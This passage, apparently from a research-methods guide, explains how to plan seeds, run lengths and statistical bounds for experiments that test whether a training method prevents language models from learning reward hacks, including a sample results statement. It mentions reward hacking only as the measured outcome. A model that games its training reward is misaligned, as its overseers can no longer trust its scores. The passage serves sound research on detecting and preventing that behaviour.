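Choosing the length of each run is harder because the error formula assumes the length is already fixed. The table shows five ways to spend 40,000 training steps on two arms. The standard errors assume that runs differ by 8 points and that each model gets enough rollouts to make the testing error negligible.

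| Plan | Standard error of the difference at the shared length | Upper bound if no treated run hacks |
|---|---|---|
| 20 runs per arm, 1,000 steps | 2.5 points | 14% by step 1,000 |
| 10 runs per arm, 2,000 steps | 3.6 points | 26% by step 2,000 |
| 8 runs per arm, 2,000 steps, with one treated run extended to 10,000 | 4.0 points | 31% by step 2,000 |
| 5 runs per arm, 4,000 steps | 5.1 points | 45% by step 4,000 |
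| 2 runs per arm, 10,000 steps | 8.0 points | 78% by step 10,000 |

Researchers should choose the run length first, because there is nothing to compare if the baseline has not started to hack. One or two baseline pilots can show roughly when hacking begins. The main runs should continue well past that point, and most of the remaining compute can go towards more runs.

For a claim about preventing hacking, the plan with one extended run is probably the best of the five. It is slightly less precise at step 2,000 but shows what happens later. If the chance of onset were the same at every step, the 8,000 extra steps would be equally informative in one extended run or four new ones. The extended run is more useful if hacking builds up slowly, while new runs are more useful if some runs are prone to hacking from the start.

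Tomilin and colleagues conclude from their benchmark that running more than five seeds brings little benefit on most tasks, because each additional seed takes the same compute but narrows the interval less than the one before. That is reasonable for estimating an average score. For an absence claim, however, going from five clean runs to twenty lowers the upper bound from 45% to 14%, which may well be worth the compute.

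### Claims from a single large run

A group that can train a large model only once can still make existence claims and claims about that one model. Verma accepts a single-run result when repeated measurements within the run show how much the result varies, as with text generation speed. By that standard, one run cannot support a claim that training produced a 2-point gain or that results are stable across runs.

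Smaller models can provide the missing repeats. Researchers could train ten runs per arm at a small size and several more at an intermediate size, to see whether the share of hacking runs changes with scale. They would then write down a prediction for the large model before training it. Deng and colleagues' simulator used runs of a small model to predict onset in a larger one, which is encouraging. But the larger model was only about seven times the size, so a prediction for a model a hundred times larger would be much less certain.

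Studies that compare model sizes often have fewer runs at the largest sizes, which is acceptable if they disclose it. In one set of experiments, *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* uses three to five seeds for each smaller size and one to three for the two largest, and it states which results rest on one or two runs. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* has two seeds at 72 billion parameters that were not in the registered plan, and it lists them as a deviation.

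A clean result from the large run would add only modest support. If the method does nothing at the large scale and 80% of large runs hack, as in the small baseline arm, one treated run would still be clean 20% of the time. A clean result is therefore at most five times as likely if the method works as it is if the method does nothing. That figure depends on the untested assumption that large baseline runs hack as often as small ones. If the group can do a second large run, using it for the baseline would at least show whether large models can learn the hack in this environment.

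With one large run and the small-model experiment above, the group could write:

> Our 70-billion-parameter model produced no hacks in 3,000 independent test rollouts, which puts its hack rate below about 0.1% on tasks like these. In ten runs per arm with a 3-billion-parameter model, the method reduced the number of runs that learned to hack within 2,000 steps from eight to zero. We have not measured how much results vary between runs at 70 billion parameters.
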